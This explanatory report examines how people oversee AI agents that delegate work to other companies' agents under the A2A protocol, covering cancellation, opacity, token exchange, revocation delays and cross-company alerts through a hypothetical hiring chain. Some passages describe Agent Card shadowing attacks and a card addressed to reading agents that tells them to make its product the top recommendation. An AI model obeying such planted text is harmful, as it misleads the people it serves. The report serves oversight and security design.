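# Human oversight when AI agents call other companies' agents

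## How one company's agent comes to depend on another's

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it plan, use tools and take actions over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents. In April 2025 Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a common format in which agents from different makers can exchange work. A company's agent can use it to hand part of a job to an agent that another company runs. Companies build their agents on different models and platforms, and common protocols aim to save them from building a separate connection for each pairing, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

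The drawback is that people at the first company come to rely on work done on someone else's computers, under someone else's instructions, and often by a model from a supplier they have no dealings with. Human oversight of an agent means that the people responsible for it can see and understand what it is doing, and can step in. When one company's agent calls another's, the people responsible for the two agents work for different firms.

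### Calling a tool and delegating to an agent

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's work as a loop. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent. The software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. An operator can also add approval checkpoints to the harness, so that the agent waits for a person before it sends an email or spends money, for example. A checkpoint covers only the agent whose harness contains it, so even if a company puts one on every action of its own agent, those checkpoints do not cover what an outside agent does.

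An ordinary tool call fits inside the loop. For example, a hiring agent that needs an interview slot sends a date range to a calendar service and gets back a list of free hours. Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which each tool's input and output are described and the calling application controls the connection. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) contrasts this with delegation, using the example of a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The restaurant's agent reads its own inventory system as a tool, then asks a supplier's agent to find the ingredient. The supplier's agent may take several turns over the work, suggest a substitute if the item is out of stock, or pause until it gets more information or an authorisation. Jones and Blount write that the remote agent "owns its execution". It may use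 private information and tools of its own, and the restaurant's agent needs no access to either.

Delegating to an agent differs from calling a tool in who decides how to do the work. The difference isn't in the code behind the address, since a firm can offer the same service either way. Jones and Blount accept that a simple enough skill could just as well appear as a tool.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), goes further. It reserves the word "delegation" for tasks more complex than a software subroutine would handle, and proposes that proper delegation should also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. When an agent accepts a request from another firm's agent, it gains discretion over the task, but the message doesn't settle who answers for the result. That depends on contracts and law, which may not settle it either.

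### A hiring chain

Suppose firm A, an employer, runs a hiring agent that sorts applications and draws up a shortlist. One applicant lists three past jobs, a present job and a degree from a foreign university. A's agent sends the CV and a scan of the degree certificate to a background-check agent at firm B and asks it to confirm the jobs and the degree. B's agent writes to the employers itself, but it has no good way to judge the certificate, so it passes the scan to a document-checking agent at firm C. C's agent returns a finding, which B's agent works into a report for A's agent. A's agent then moves the applicant up or down the list.

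Each of the three agents runs on a model from a different supplier, so six companies have a part in one decision about one person. Six is a low count, because one company may be responsible for the model, another for the agent built on it, and a third for running that agent, as Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Mila research institute in Quebec. If A had bought its hiring agent from a vendor, there would be seven companies.

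The calling agent hands over a subtask, and the receiving agent, at another firm, takes it on. B's agent is both. A delegation chain is the sequence that forms when a receiving agent passes part of the work to another agent.

A person may have chosen every link in such a chain, or only some of them. A's purchasing department might have signed a contract with B, while B's agent found C's by itself. Under A2A, a firm can publish an Agent Card, a short file at a standard web address that describes what its agent does, how to reach it and what security it requires. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) observe in *We Have All the Cards* that a calling agent can fetch the card, read it and decide whether to use the service without human review. It is therefore possible that nobody at A or B decided that C should handle the applicant's certificate. The firm that wants the business also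 writes the card. In one of the 310 public cards that the researchers collected, the firm told any agent reading it that its product "should be the top recommendation" for a certain kind of request. A digital signature can prove who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but the card's claims can still be false.

Meaning can also shift during a handoff. Reid and colleagues describe cases in which two firms use the same field name for different things and neither agent registers an error. Suppose C's agent marks the certificate "verified", meaning that the scan shows no sign of tampering. A's agent may treat the word as confirmation from the university. The shortlist would then be wrong even though both agents worked as designed. Tomašev and colleagues worry that in longer chains, small mismatches of intent will pass from agent to agent unchecked if each one complies with any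 request that does not break its safety rules. They propose building agents that sometimes stop to question an instruction or ask for a human check.

### Who counts as an overseer

An overseer is a person whom a firm assigns to watch an agent and who can intervene in what it does. At firm A, the recruiter who reads the shortlist is an overseer only if A has given her a way to pause the agent. An IT administrator who never reads an application may well have that control instead. At B, a case reviewer looks at reports that B's agent has flagged as doubtful, and at C, a document examiner does the same for scans. The model suppliers' staff can cut off a customer, but they are not overseers because nobody has assigned them to watch this agent or this hiring decision. The applicant, who has the most at stake, has no oversight role.

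Even within one firm, human oversight can be limited. A recruiter with four hundred applications a week will not read every message that her agent sends to B. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. They write that it is crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

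### Four powers that come apart

Overseers may have any of four powers: to see what an agent does, to stop their own company's agent, to stop another company's agent, and to undo what an agent has done. When one company runs every agent, its staff can in principle see and stop all of them, but may be unable to undo what they have done. When different companies run the agents, these powers are split among the companies' overseers.

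Suppose the applicant wrote on the form that nobody should contact her current employer, and A's agent left this out when it passed the case to B. An hour later the recruiter notices and pauses A's agent, which stops sending messages and changing rankings. But B's agent already has the task, and because it runs on B's machines, with B's credentials and on a model that B pays for, it continues down its list of employers. Five minutes after the pause, it emails the applicant's manager to confirm her job title.

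The recruiter could therefore stop her own agent but not B's, because her pause acted on A's harness and B's agent does not run in it. Before pausing, A's agent could have asked B's agent to cancel, but B's software and policies would have determined what happened next. A might also withdraw a credential that B's agent uses to read A's files, or B's model supplier might cut B off. Such measures work only if the agent needs what is withdrawn, and B's agent needed nothing more from A to send an email.

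The recruiter also loses sight of some of the work, which is less obvious. She can look up what her own agent sent to B, but she cannot tell from A's records whether the email has gone out yet, and she may not know that C now has a scan of the certificate. Reid and colleagues call this cross-organisational opacity: each organisation keeps its own logs and monitoring, and these stay separate unless somebody has built shared infrastructure to connect them. Nugteren likewise finds that each actor sees only its own part of the system and that patterns across the whole go undetected.

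B's case reviewer can halt B's agent at once, but he has no reason to, because the applicant's instruction never reached B and the request looks ordinary to him. The recruiter knows about the fault but cannot stop B's agent from doing the damage. The recruiter can warn the reviewer only by phone or through a channel the firms have agreed on, and B's agent keeps running in the meantime.

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not reverse those already taken, including the email. Tomašev and colleagues separate reversible tasks, such as drafting an email, from irreversible ones, such as sending it, and argue for stricter limits on the irreversible kind. Actions that involve another company are harder to reverse. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation or sent data to it, its own organisation cannot take this back alone.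 It depends on the other side's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the courts, all of which move at human speed or slower. A could ask C to delete the scan, and C might agree, but the applicant's manager would still know that she is looking for another job.

How much A can demand of B depends on the rules that bind them both, and Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by those rules. The hiring chain does not fit neatly into one tier. A has a contract with B, and B may have accepted C's terms of service, but A and C have no agreement.

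### How far such chains had spread by late 2026

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that more than 150 organisations supported A2A in April 2026, up from more than 50 a year earlier, though an organisation can support a standard without running anything on it. Microsoft and Amazon had built the protocol into their platforms for making agents. The foundation, which hosts the project, also reported working deployments in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but it did not name any two firms whose agents were working together.

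There was much less public evidence of use. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 valid Agent Cards. Other counts differ, partly because researchers search different places. The software-interface analyst Kin Lane reports 934 cards that conform to the standard in *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (Lane, 2026), though the card for the social network X belongs to a documentation platform. In July, Lane's website, API Evangelist (2026), noted that the card of the software company Pydantic gives MCP, the tool standard, as its preferred connection. Counting cards can't establish how much companies use one another's agents, because a card shows only that somebody has advertised an agent, and companies that connect their agents privately need not publish one.

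Interviews give a better view of private use. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and concluded that by mid-2026 organisations had plenty of agents but rarely connected them on purpose. They spoke to a selection of firms and did not conduct a survey. Their finding is compatible with the Linux Foundation's claim of production use, since a company can run A2A entirely among its own agents, as the cloud data company Eon did. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Eon's engineers describe moving three specialist agents of an in-house assistant behind the protocol. A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about the origin of an answer for a second person to check it. The engineers would choose A2A again, but both gaps would matter more between firms,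 where staff cannot simply ask a colleague for the missing information.

In most deployments that cross company lines, the agent has dealt with a person at the other company. Reid and colleagues cite Pactum, whose agents negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart within limits that Walmart sets, and HappyRobot, whose agents negotiate freight rates by phone and email for operators such as DHL and Ryder. Walmart's suppliers still responded through human staff, and the freight carriers mostly did too. Reid and colleagues regard an agent on the supplier's side as a near-term extension of a system that already works.

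## The Agent2Agent protocol: what the calling firm can see and cancel

When both companies run agents, A2A defines how the calling firm can follow and cancel the work. According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), Google donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, soon after its release, with Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding members. IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025. The project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026 and moved on 17 August to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools.

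The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* contains the official rules. Rules that use the word "must" bind every agent that claims to follow the standard, while "should" marks advice and "may" marks permission. None of these rules is a legal duty. If B's agent ignores a "must", it no longer conforms to A2A, but A has a legal claim against B only if their contract or some law provides one.

### One task from start to finish

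In the hiring chain, A's agent starts by reading B's Agent Card, which describes B's agent and shows whether it can send updates by streaming and by webhook.

B may sign the card. Its software puts the contents into a standard order and spacing, then computes a signature over the result with B's private key. A's agent formats the card the same way and checks the signature against B's public key. If anyone has changed the card since B signed it, the check fails. This helps against an attack that Ghumare describes and the security company Palo Alto Networks calls shadowing. The attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the attacker's server.

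Signing is optional, however, and the specification only recommends that calling agents verify a signature before they trust a card. An attacker can also sign a false card with its own key, so A needs a reliable way to know which key belongs to B. Even a genuine card doesn't establish whether B should be trusted with A's data, and Ghumare advises developers to decide that separately. The card also has no field for the outside agents that B's agent relies on, so A cannot learn about C from B's card.

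A's agent then sends a message with the CV, the scan and a request in ordinary language. B's agent chooses whether to answer directly or create a task, the unit of delegated work in A2A, and give it an identifier. If the job is simple, B's agent may just send back an answer, and A has no task to follow or cancel.

By default, A's agent now waits, because the call returns only when the task has ended or paused. Ghumare reports that this surprises almost everyone who builds a first A2A client, since long jobs run into time limits. While it waits, A's agent also lacks the identifier it needs to cancel the task, because B's server creates the identifier and sends it in the reply. A's developers can avoid this by asking for an immediate reply or by opening a stream, which begins with the task's details. A's staff could also find the task through ListTasks, an operation new in version 1.0 that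 returns the tasks a caller may see.

A task begins as "submitted" and moves to "working". It can pause as "input required", when the agent needs more information, or as "authorisation required", when the agent needs a credential or an approval. It ends as "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or, if the agent declines the work, "rejected". Once a task has ended, it can't restart, and any further message to it produces an error.

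A's agent can learn of these changes in three ways. It can poll, asking for the current state at intervals; if it asks every ten minutes, its information may be ten minutes old. It can keep a stream open and receive each change as it happens. Or it can register a webhook, an address at A to which B's server sends updates. B's server must try each webhook at least once but may give up after repeated failures. Polling is always available, but the other two methods work only if B supports them.

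B's agent can attach progress notes to its updates, such as "two of three employers have replied". The A2A specification warns against relying on these notes for critical information. A calling agent that loses its connection may miss some, and B's agent determines which ones stay in the task's history.

When B's agent finishes, it attaches the background report to the task as an artifact, A2A's term for an output, and marks the task completed. A may have seen only the statuses "submitted", "working" and "completed".

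### Why the receiving agent stays opaque

The protocol limits what the calling firm can see by design. One of the specification's guiding principles is "opaque execution", meaning that agents work together using their declared capabilities and the information they exchange, without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. Google's version 0.2.1 of the specification, from 2025, already included this aim.

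A2A doesn't require A's agent to understand the inner workings of B's, partly because the two firms would then have to build their agents alike or adapt them to each other, which A2A exists to avoid. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* gives two more reasons, data privacy and the protection of intellectual property. Both apply to B. Its method of checking backgrounds is what it sells, and its agent also handles files about people who have applied to other employers, which A has no legitimate reason to read.

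The cost falls on A's overseer. Through A2A, the recruiter cannot see any of the following unless B chooses to disclose it:

- which model B's agent runs on, and who supplies it
- the instructions B has given the agent, and the agent's plan for this applicant
- the tools it uses and what it sends through them, including emails to employers
- what it has stored from this job or earlier ones
- whether B's case reviewer has looked at the file
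- that C has the scan, or how far C has got with it

The protocol lets B's agent mention C in a progress note or attach a list of everyone it contacted, and A could require either in its contract. The specification also recommends that agents provide audit trails for sensitive operations. But it doesn't define a way for a calling agent to read them, so A would have to arrange access with B separately.

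### What CancelTask requires

A2A has one operation for stopping work, CancelTask. A's agent sends the task's identifier, and B's server must check that the caller has access to the task, attempt the cancellation and return the task in its updated state. The specification states that success is not guaranteed. Its definition of CancelTask sets no time limit and has no rule for actions already under way, such as a batch of emails that B's agent has half sent. If A wants B's agent to stop within a minute, A has to put that in the contract.

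B decides who may cancel a task. The specification requires B's server to check every request, but it leaves the access rules to each agent's operator, who might grant access to one user, to everyone with a certain role, or to a whole company. If the hiring agent has failed and A's IT administrator tries to cancel the task with her own credentials, B's server may not recognise her as authorised to do so.

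A cancellation request fails with a "not cancelable" error if the task has already ended, and with a "not found" error if the task doesn't exist. B's server should also return "not found" if the caller has no access to the task, because a different error would let outsiders discover which tasks exist. "Not found" can also mean that B has already cancelled the task and deleted its record. An administrator who gets this error in an emergency therefore can't tell whether the work has stopped or the server has refused her request. Repeating the request does no harm, but it may not tell her which happened.

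Some agents have no working cancellation. The specification requires every implementation to support CancelTask, but accepts that cancellation may be unavailable at a given stage of a task. In *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, the sample agent's cancellation code only raises the error "cancel not supported". The sample has almost nothing to cancel, but a developer who extends it to longer jobs would have to write the cancellation code. Google Cloud also hedges on its reference page for cancelling a task: "If supported one should expect no more task updates". An agent could stop sending updates and still be working.

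A can't find out from B's Agent Card whether cancellation works. The card has fields for streaming and webhook support but none for cancellation, so A would have to ask B or run a test before relying on cancellation.

The calling agent has no operation for pausing a task either. An overseer who only suspects a problem can cancel the task and lose it, or let it run while she investigates. She can also send the running task another message. For the applicant who didn't want her present employer contacted, a message saying so would have been better than cancellation, since B's agent could have carried on with the other checks. But under the specification, agents "may" accept extra messages during a task but don't have to. B's agent might also read the message too late.

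A cancellation request travels as fast as any other web request. Most of the response time is likely to come from the time A's staff need to notice a fault in a task still marked "working", and from the time B's software takes to handle the request once it arrives.

### A cancels while C is mid-task

Suppose the applicant withdraws and asks A to stop all checks. By then B's agent has sent C's agent the scan of her degree certificate. Two tasks now exist, one that B's agent is doing for A's and one that C's agent is doing for B's.

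The definition of CancelTask doesn't require B's agent to pass the cancellation on. B's agent can send C its own CancelTask request, since it is the calling agent for C's task, but only if B's developers have built it to do so. They must also have built it to record which outgoing task belongs to which incoming one, because an A2A task has no field for a parent task. If they haven't done this, the morning could go as follows.

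| Time | Event | B's task, as A sees it | C's task, as B sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A's agent sends the case to B's agent | Working | None yet |
| 10:04 | B's agent sends the scan to C's agent | Working | Working |
| 10:10 | A's agent cancels, and B's agent stops its own work | Cancelled | Working |
| 10:25 | C's agent emails the university about the applicant | Cancelled | Working |
| 10:40 | C's agent returns its finding to B's agent | Cancelled | Completed |

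Every agent here has followed the specification. A's recruiter has a record marked "cancelled" and could tell the applicant in good faith that the checks have stopped, even though C's agent will write to her university 15 minutes later.

A cannot cancel C's task directly because it doesn't know the task's identifier and C has given it no access. Even if B disclosed the identifier, C's server should respond to A that no such task exists. A could withdraw credentials it has issued, but C holds none from A. B's case reviewer is the only overseer with access to both tasks, and he has little reason to reopen a case that A has cancelled.

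If B's agent does forward the cancellation, C's agent may have already finished or may not support cancellation. A might never learn of either failure, because A2A doesn't tie the state of B's task to the state of C's, so B's agent can report "cancelled" in both cases. Even if C's agent stops immediately, C still has the scan. For each further firm in a delegation chain, one more agent has to forward the cancellation and one more has to carry it out.

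### Requests for approval that travel back up the chain

A2A does define a way for a called agent to send a request back to its caller. Suppose the university will confirm a degree only with the graduate's consent, and C's agent has no proof of consent. C's agent then sets its task to "authorisation required" and must include an explanation, unless the firms have settled the details some other way. B's agent may deal with the request itself, refer it to B's case reviewer, or set its own task to "authorisation required", which passes the request to A's agent. A's agent can then put it to the recruiter, who may be the first person in the chain able to ask the applicant directly.

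In this way an overseer at A can have a say in an action two companies away, which she can't do through her own checkpoints or CancelTask. But this works only if C's agent stops to ask and B's agent passes the question on. B's agent also writes its own explanation when it pauses its task, so the recruiter reads B's account of C's request.

The pause may also end without her involvement. The specification recommends sending an approval or credential straight to the agent that needs it, over a separate secure channel, because agents in the chain can read anything that passes through it. Once C's agent has what it needs from any source, it may continue without waiting for a message from B's agent. If B's agent isn't following updates at that moment, it may not notice that work has resumed.

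"Authorisation required" can also be a routine request for a credential rather than a question for a person. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy* documents a commercial gateway, software that sits between agents and checks their traffic, which uses the equivalent state in version 0.3. When a request lacks a second access credential, the gateway returns a challenge with details of where to get one. Someone may have to log in to get it, but logging in is different from judging whether a particular action is wise.

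A2A does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it, according to a draft passage of its specification. The passage is cited in *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) by AGNTCY, an open-source project that develops identity and access software for agents. The firms' own software, the issuer of the credential or an add-on to the protocol must settle what A2A leaves undefined. The draft specification also bars agents from treating the pause as permission, and from assuming that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages on the same task. If the recruiter approves one email to the university, A2A alone doesn't establish whether C's agent may send a reminder the following week.

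In an IT operations example from AGNTCY, an engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout has slowed down, and to fix it if that is safe. The agent delegates to a specialist agent, which finds that restarting the payments service would solve the problem. A rule requires approval for restarts, so the specialist's task pauses, then the first agent's, and the engineer sees the proposed restart next to her original request. AGNTCY argues that she needs both to judge well. The permission she gives can be narrower than her request, covering one restart of one service, which is a limit that software can enforce, unlike "if that is safe".

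Parts of this flow did not exist when AGNTCY published the example in August 2026. Developers still needed a standard way for an agent to declare the operation it wants, a link between approval rules and A2A's paused state, and a common format for the resulting permission. AGNTCY makes software for this purpose, so it has an interest in pointing out the gap. But the specification supports AGNTCY's main point, because it leaves authorisation logic to each implementation.

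### Tool calls under MCP, and the break in the trace

An overseer can see more in an MCP request than in an A2A message, because an MCP tool call names the tool. If A's own agent sent the emails through an MCP tool, A's administrator could write a rule that holds every call to that tool until a person approves it. An A2A message has no such field, so B's agent works out from the text what A's agent wants. B's card lists named skills, but AGNTCY points out that those names never appear in the request. A can therefore allow or block messages to B, but it has no standard way to allow background checks while forbidding contact with a current employer. It can only write that restriction in the message and trust B's agent to comply.

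AGNTCY proposes an A2A extension in which the calling agent declares the skill, actions and data it expects the work to involve. The receiving agent would refuse anything beyond the declaration, or pause to ask. A declaration could only narrow what the caller was already entitled to request, so that an agent couldn't gain new powers by claiming them. Nobody had registered such an extension by August 2026.

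A single job often uses both protocols. B's agent receives the case over A2A and might then call its email service over MCP. B is well placed to control that second step, in which A has no part. AGNTCY's software, for instance, can halt a tool call and send a notification to a person's device, showing which agent is trying to use which tool.

Ghumare reports that developers complain about split records, because a single request can cross from A2A into MCP and each layer keeps its own. The usual remedy is a trace identifier, a code that travels with a request so that every system handling the request can label its log entries with it. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* recommends that both sides of an A2A exchange pass these identifiers along. *Tracing Remote Agents*, from the agent-building framework AG2, shows how the calling and receiving agents' log entries then appear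 together in one view.

A single view of that kind is easy to arrange when one company runs both agents. As separate companies, A and B would have to send their records to a shared system, and B has the same reasons to refuse as it has for keeping its agent opaque. If they share only the identifier, the recruiter can quote it to B and ask what B's agent did for this applicant. B's staff could then find the entry for the email to the applicant's manager, but the manager would already have read the email.

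## Delegated credentials: stopping an agent by withdrawing its access

CancelTask stops B's agent only if B's software carries out the request. A can also try to stop the agent by withdrawing its access to something it needs. If B's agent reads applicants' files on A's servers, A can block it from opening the next file, even if the agent is faulty and nobody at B answers the phone.

Firms commonly control such access with OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets people give an application limited use of their accounts without sharing their passwords, such as when they let a scheduling app read their calendar. The core standard dates from 2012, and the main proposals for controlling AI agents build on it.

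### How a token limits an agent

Suppose A keeps applications in a document store, and outside agents fetch files from it instead of receiving copies. When the recruiter approves access for A's hiring agent, A's authorisation server, or issuer, gives the agent an access token, a digital credential that the agent presents with each request to the store. The token has a scope, which lists the actions or data it permits, and usually an expiry time. If the scope covers only CVs and certificates, the store refuses a request for salary records.

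A scope is a stronger limit than an instruction in a prompt because the store enforces it whatever the agent decides to do. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that buys flights. Its user could put her card details in the prompt and tell the agent to keep to a budget, but the budget holds only if the agent behaves as expected and nobody tricks it. South, Marro and colleagues would rather have the booking service keep the card details and enforce a spending limit itself.

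OAuth was designed for human users and suits agents poorly in some respects. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, argues that when firms apply OAuth to agents unchanged, the agent either reuses the token of the person it works for, so that other services can't tell the two apart, or holds an API key (a long-lived password for software) that permits far more than the task requires. Both arrangements make it harder to stop only the agent. If the recruiter and the agent share a token, for example, A can't revoke it without cutting off the recruiter too.

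*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, recommends tokens that identify both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that exercises it. A can then tell from its logs whether the recruiter or the agent opened a file, and can block only the agent.

### Passing a narrower right down the chain

B's agent also needs to read the application. If A's agent handed over its own token, B's agent could do everything that A's agent can. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to trade one token for another. B's agent sends A's issuer the token that arrived with the request and proof of its own identity, and states which service it wants to use and with what scope. The issuer checks both credentials, applies A's policy, and either refuses or issues a new token.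 The new token might let B's agent read the CV and the certificate but not the interview notes. C's agent can later trade a token from B's agent for one that covers only the certificate.

The contents of C's token might then look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "firm-a-issuer",
  "aud": "firm-a-document-store",
  "exp": 1796638440,
  "scope": "read-certificate",
  "sub": "firm-a-recruiter",
  "act": {
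    "sub": "firm-c-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "firm-b-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "firm-a-agent"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970 (here, 10:14 on a December morning). The "sub" line after the scope identifies the recruiter as the person the agents are working for. The "act" entry is the actor record. Its outermost name, C's agent, is the current actor, and the names nested inside it are earlier actors, with the earliest one nested deepest.

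Jones and colleagues require a service to consider only the current actor and the token's top-level fields when it decides whether to allow a request. Earlier actors in the token's history are "informational only". Suppose A learns that an attacker has taken over B's agent. Under the standard, the document store may not use the presence of B's agent in the token's history as a reason to reject C's agent. A would have to find and revoke the tokens that descend from B's.

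A's staff can still read the history. Through A2A alone, the recruiter could not discover that C was involved. Here, C's agent has to present a token at A's own document store, and A's logs can show the agent's name and how it got there. They can do so only if A's issuer includes an actor record in the token, which the standard leaves to the issuer. If an exchange request identifies only the user, so does the new token, and C's agent appears in the logs as the recruiter.

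Token exchange doesn't require the new token to carry narrower rights, either. Jones and colleagues write only that it "might be" more limited. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension for agents, would prohibit each step from passing on more rights than the delegating party holds and require systems to validate the whole chain of delegations. It also recommends time limits on each delegation and would let firms cap the length of a chain.

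### Expiry, revocation and checks with the issuer

Expiry is the simplest way to end access, and it works even if nobody has noticed a fault. The examples in the token exchange standard include one token that lasts a minute and another that lasts an hour.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a request to revoke a token before it expires. The issuer accepts this request only from the application that received the token. The request is meant for cases such as a user logging out or uninstalling an app. B's agent can use it to give up its own token, but A's agent can't use it to revoke the token B's agent holds.

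A's administrator can still invalidate the tokens, because A runs the issuer, and an issuer's operator may do this at any time to counter a security threat. Salesforce used this kind of control in August 2025, when it helped revoke the tokens of Drift, a sales chat agent. If B or C runs the issuer, A has to ask that company to invalidate the tokens.

The administrator also has to revoke the right token. Many applications hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens as the old ones expire. If she revokes only the access token, the refresh token may stay valid, and the agent can use it to get a new access token immediately. If she revokes the refresh token, the current access token may keep working until it expires, because the standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

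An application cannot tell from a success code whether the issuer has revoked its token, because the issuer returns the same code when the token in the request was invalid. If the application submits a garbled copy of the token by mistake, it gets a success code while the real token stays valid.

Even after a correct revocation, the document store may keep accepting the token. Some tokens are self-contained: the store checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so it cannot detect a revocation. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that immediate revocation then requires additional communication between the issuer and the store, for which no standard existed when they wrote. Other tokens only refer to a record that the issuer keeps, so the store has to look up each token with the issuer.

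*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised that lookup. The store sends the token to the issuer, which replies whether it is active and may add its scope, user and expiry time. The issuer should not explain why a token is inactive. The store may save and reuse replies, which reduces traffic but delays the effect of a revocation. If it keeps each reply for five minutes, a revoked token can work for up to five minutes more. Richer notes that operators of highly sensitive systems can switch off saved replies, but the store must then query the issuer for every request.

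*AI Identity* describes another design, the token vault, which keeps the token and gives the agent only a reference to it. In principle, whoever runs the vault can cut the agent off immediately by refusing the reference, because the agent has no token of its own to keep using.

### Three links with ten-minute tokens

In a chain of exchanges, these delays can add up. According to Jones and colleagues, an exchange doesn't create a "tight linkage" between the old token and the new one, so revoking the old one doesn't by itself revoke the new one. Whether an issuer passes revocations on depends on how its operator has built it.

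Now suppose A, B and C each run their own issuer, and every token is self-contained and lasts ten minutes. At 10:00 A's issuer gives A's agent a token, which the agent uses to call B. B's issuer exchanges it for a second token, which B's agent uses to call C. C's issuer exchanges that for a third token, which lets C's agent search a database of university degrees. Seconds after 10:00 the applicant withdraws and A revokes the first token, but nobody tells B's issuer or C's.

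| Token | Latest issue, if each token is full-length | Expiry, if each token is full-length | Expiry, if no token may outlast its parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's agent | 10:00 | 10:10 | 10:10 |
| B's agent | Just before 10:10 | Just before 10:20 | 10:10 |
| C's agent | Just before 10:20 | Just before 10:30 | 10:10 |

C's agent can therefore search the database for nearly 30 minutes after A has revoked the token. The longest possible delay is the number of links multiplied by the lifetime of a token, so with one-hour tokens it would be nearly three hours. The delay would be shorter in most chains. If the agents trade their tokens within seconds of receiving them, all three expire soon after 10:10.

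If no issuer lets a new token outlast the one it replaces, access ends by 10:10 however long the chain is. Token exchange permits this rule but doesn't require it, and the rule is awkward for slow jobs. B's agent may wait days for a former employer to reply, and it would need a new token from the start of the chain every ten minutes. B might ask for a refresh token instead. Jones and colleagues expect issuers to withhold refresh tokens in most exchanges, but allow them for work that has to continue after the original credential expires. With a refresh token, the agent can keep renewing its access past both the 10-minute and 30-minute limits, until the refresh token expires or somebody revokes it.

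If the database checks every use with the issuer and saves no replies, C's agent can finish about one more call, the one already in progress when the revocation takes effect. But the database would check with C's issuer, which issued the third token and has no record of what A revoked. The check stops C's agent only if C's issuer has been notified of the revocation or checks with the earlier issuers before replying. All of these delays start at revocation, and A's staff must first notice that something is wrong.

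### Alerts between companies

An issuer can learn of a revocation at another company if the companies send each other alerts. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how one company sends signed security alerts to another. The sender can push each alert as it arises, or the receiver can collect alerts at intervals.

Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025) define the alerts themselves in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP) and intend them for "human or robotic users". One type, "session revoked", reports that a login session has ended. Another, "token claims change", reports that a fact in a token has changed and gives the new value. An alert can include both the time of the change and the time the sender issued the alert, so the receiver can work out the delay. In one of CAEP's invented examples, the delay is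 168 seconds.

With such a connection in place, A could tell B's issuer at 10:01 that it had revoked the first token. B's issuer could then refuse to trade that token, revoke the second if it had already issued it, and alert C's issuer. Each step needs purpose-built software. B's issuer has to record which of its tokens derive from A's, just as B's agent has to record which outgoing task belongs to which incoming one before it can forward a cancellation.

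Under the framework, each deployment decides whether an alert is only information or something the receiver must act on, so B could follow the framework and still only write A's alert to a log. The framework therefore doesn't guarantee the "instant security coordination across all connected systems worldwide" that the OpenID Foundation (2025) announced when it approved the two specifications in September 2025. If A wants B to revoke tokens within a minute of an alert, it needs a contract that requires this.

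The framework also has no standard way to identify an AI agent. An alert can describe its subject in terms such as a user, device, session, application or group, and firms may add their own categories. A and B would have to agree on whether B's agent counts as a user or an application. If the sender has marked part of the description as critical and the receiver can't process that part, the receiver must discard the alert.

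Some large companies have connected their systems in this way. Slides from the 2026 FOSDEM open-source conference list Apple, Disney and Thales among the framework's supporters, based on product documents and a survey at an industry test event. But a company can support the framework for employee logins without using it for agents, so the list doesn't show that anyone was using these alerts to stop another company's agent.

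### A spending limit that the agent never rechecked

Alerts can matter even when nobody wants to stop the agent altogether. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises a procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Server maintenance stretches the agent's negotiations with suppliers' agents over several days. Partway through, the person responsible realises that she meant to authorise $10,000 and lowers the limit in the company's access management system.

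The agent checks its limit only once, at the start of the negotiation. It agrees to a purchase above $10,000, and the supplier's agent accepts. The company sets the correct limit before the deal closes, but no software checks the limit again. The company's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

A short-lived token containing the limit would have helped, because the agent would have had to renew it during the negotiation and the new token would have contained the $10,000 limit. But an agent that still had $20,000 in its notes might have offered that much anyway. The limit holds only if the service that accepts the order checks it. The marketplace could have asked the buyer's issuer about the token just before closing the sale, or the buyer could have sent the marketplace a "token claims change" alert with the new limit.

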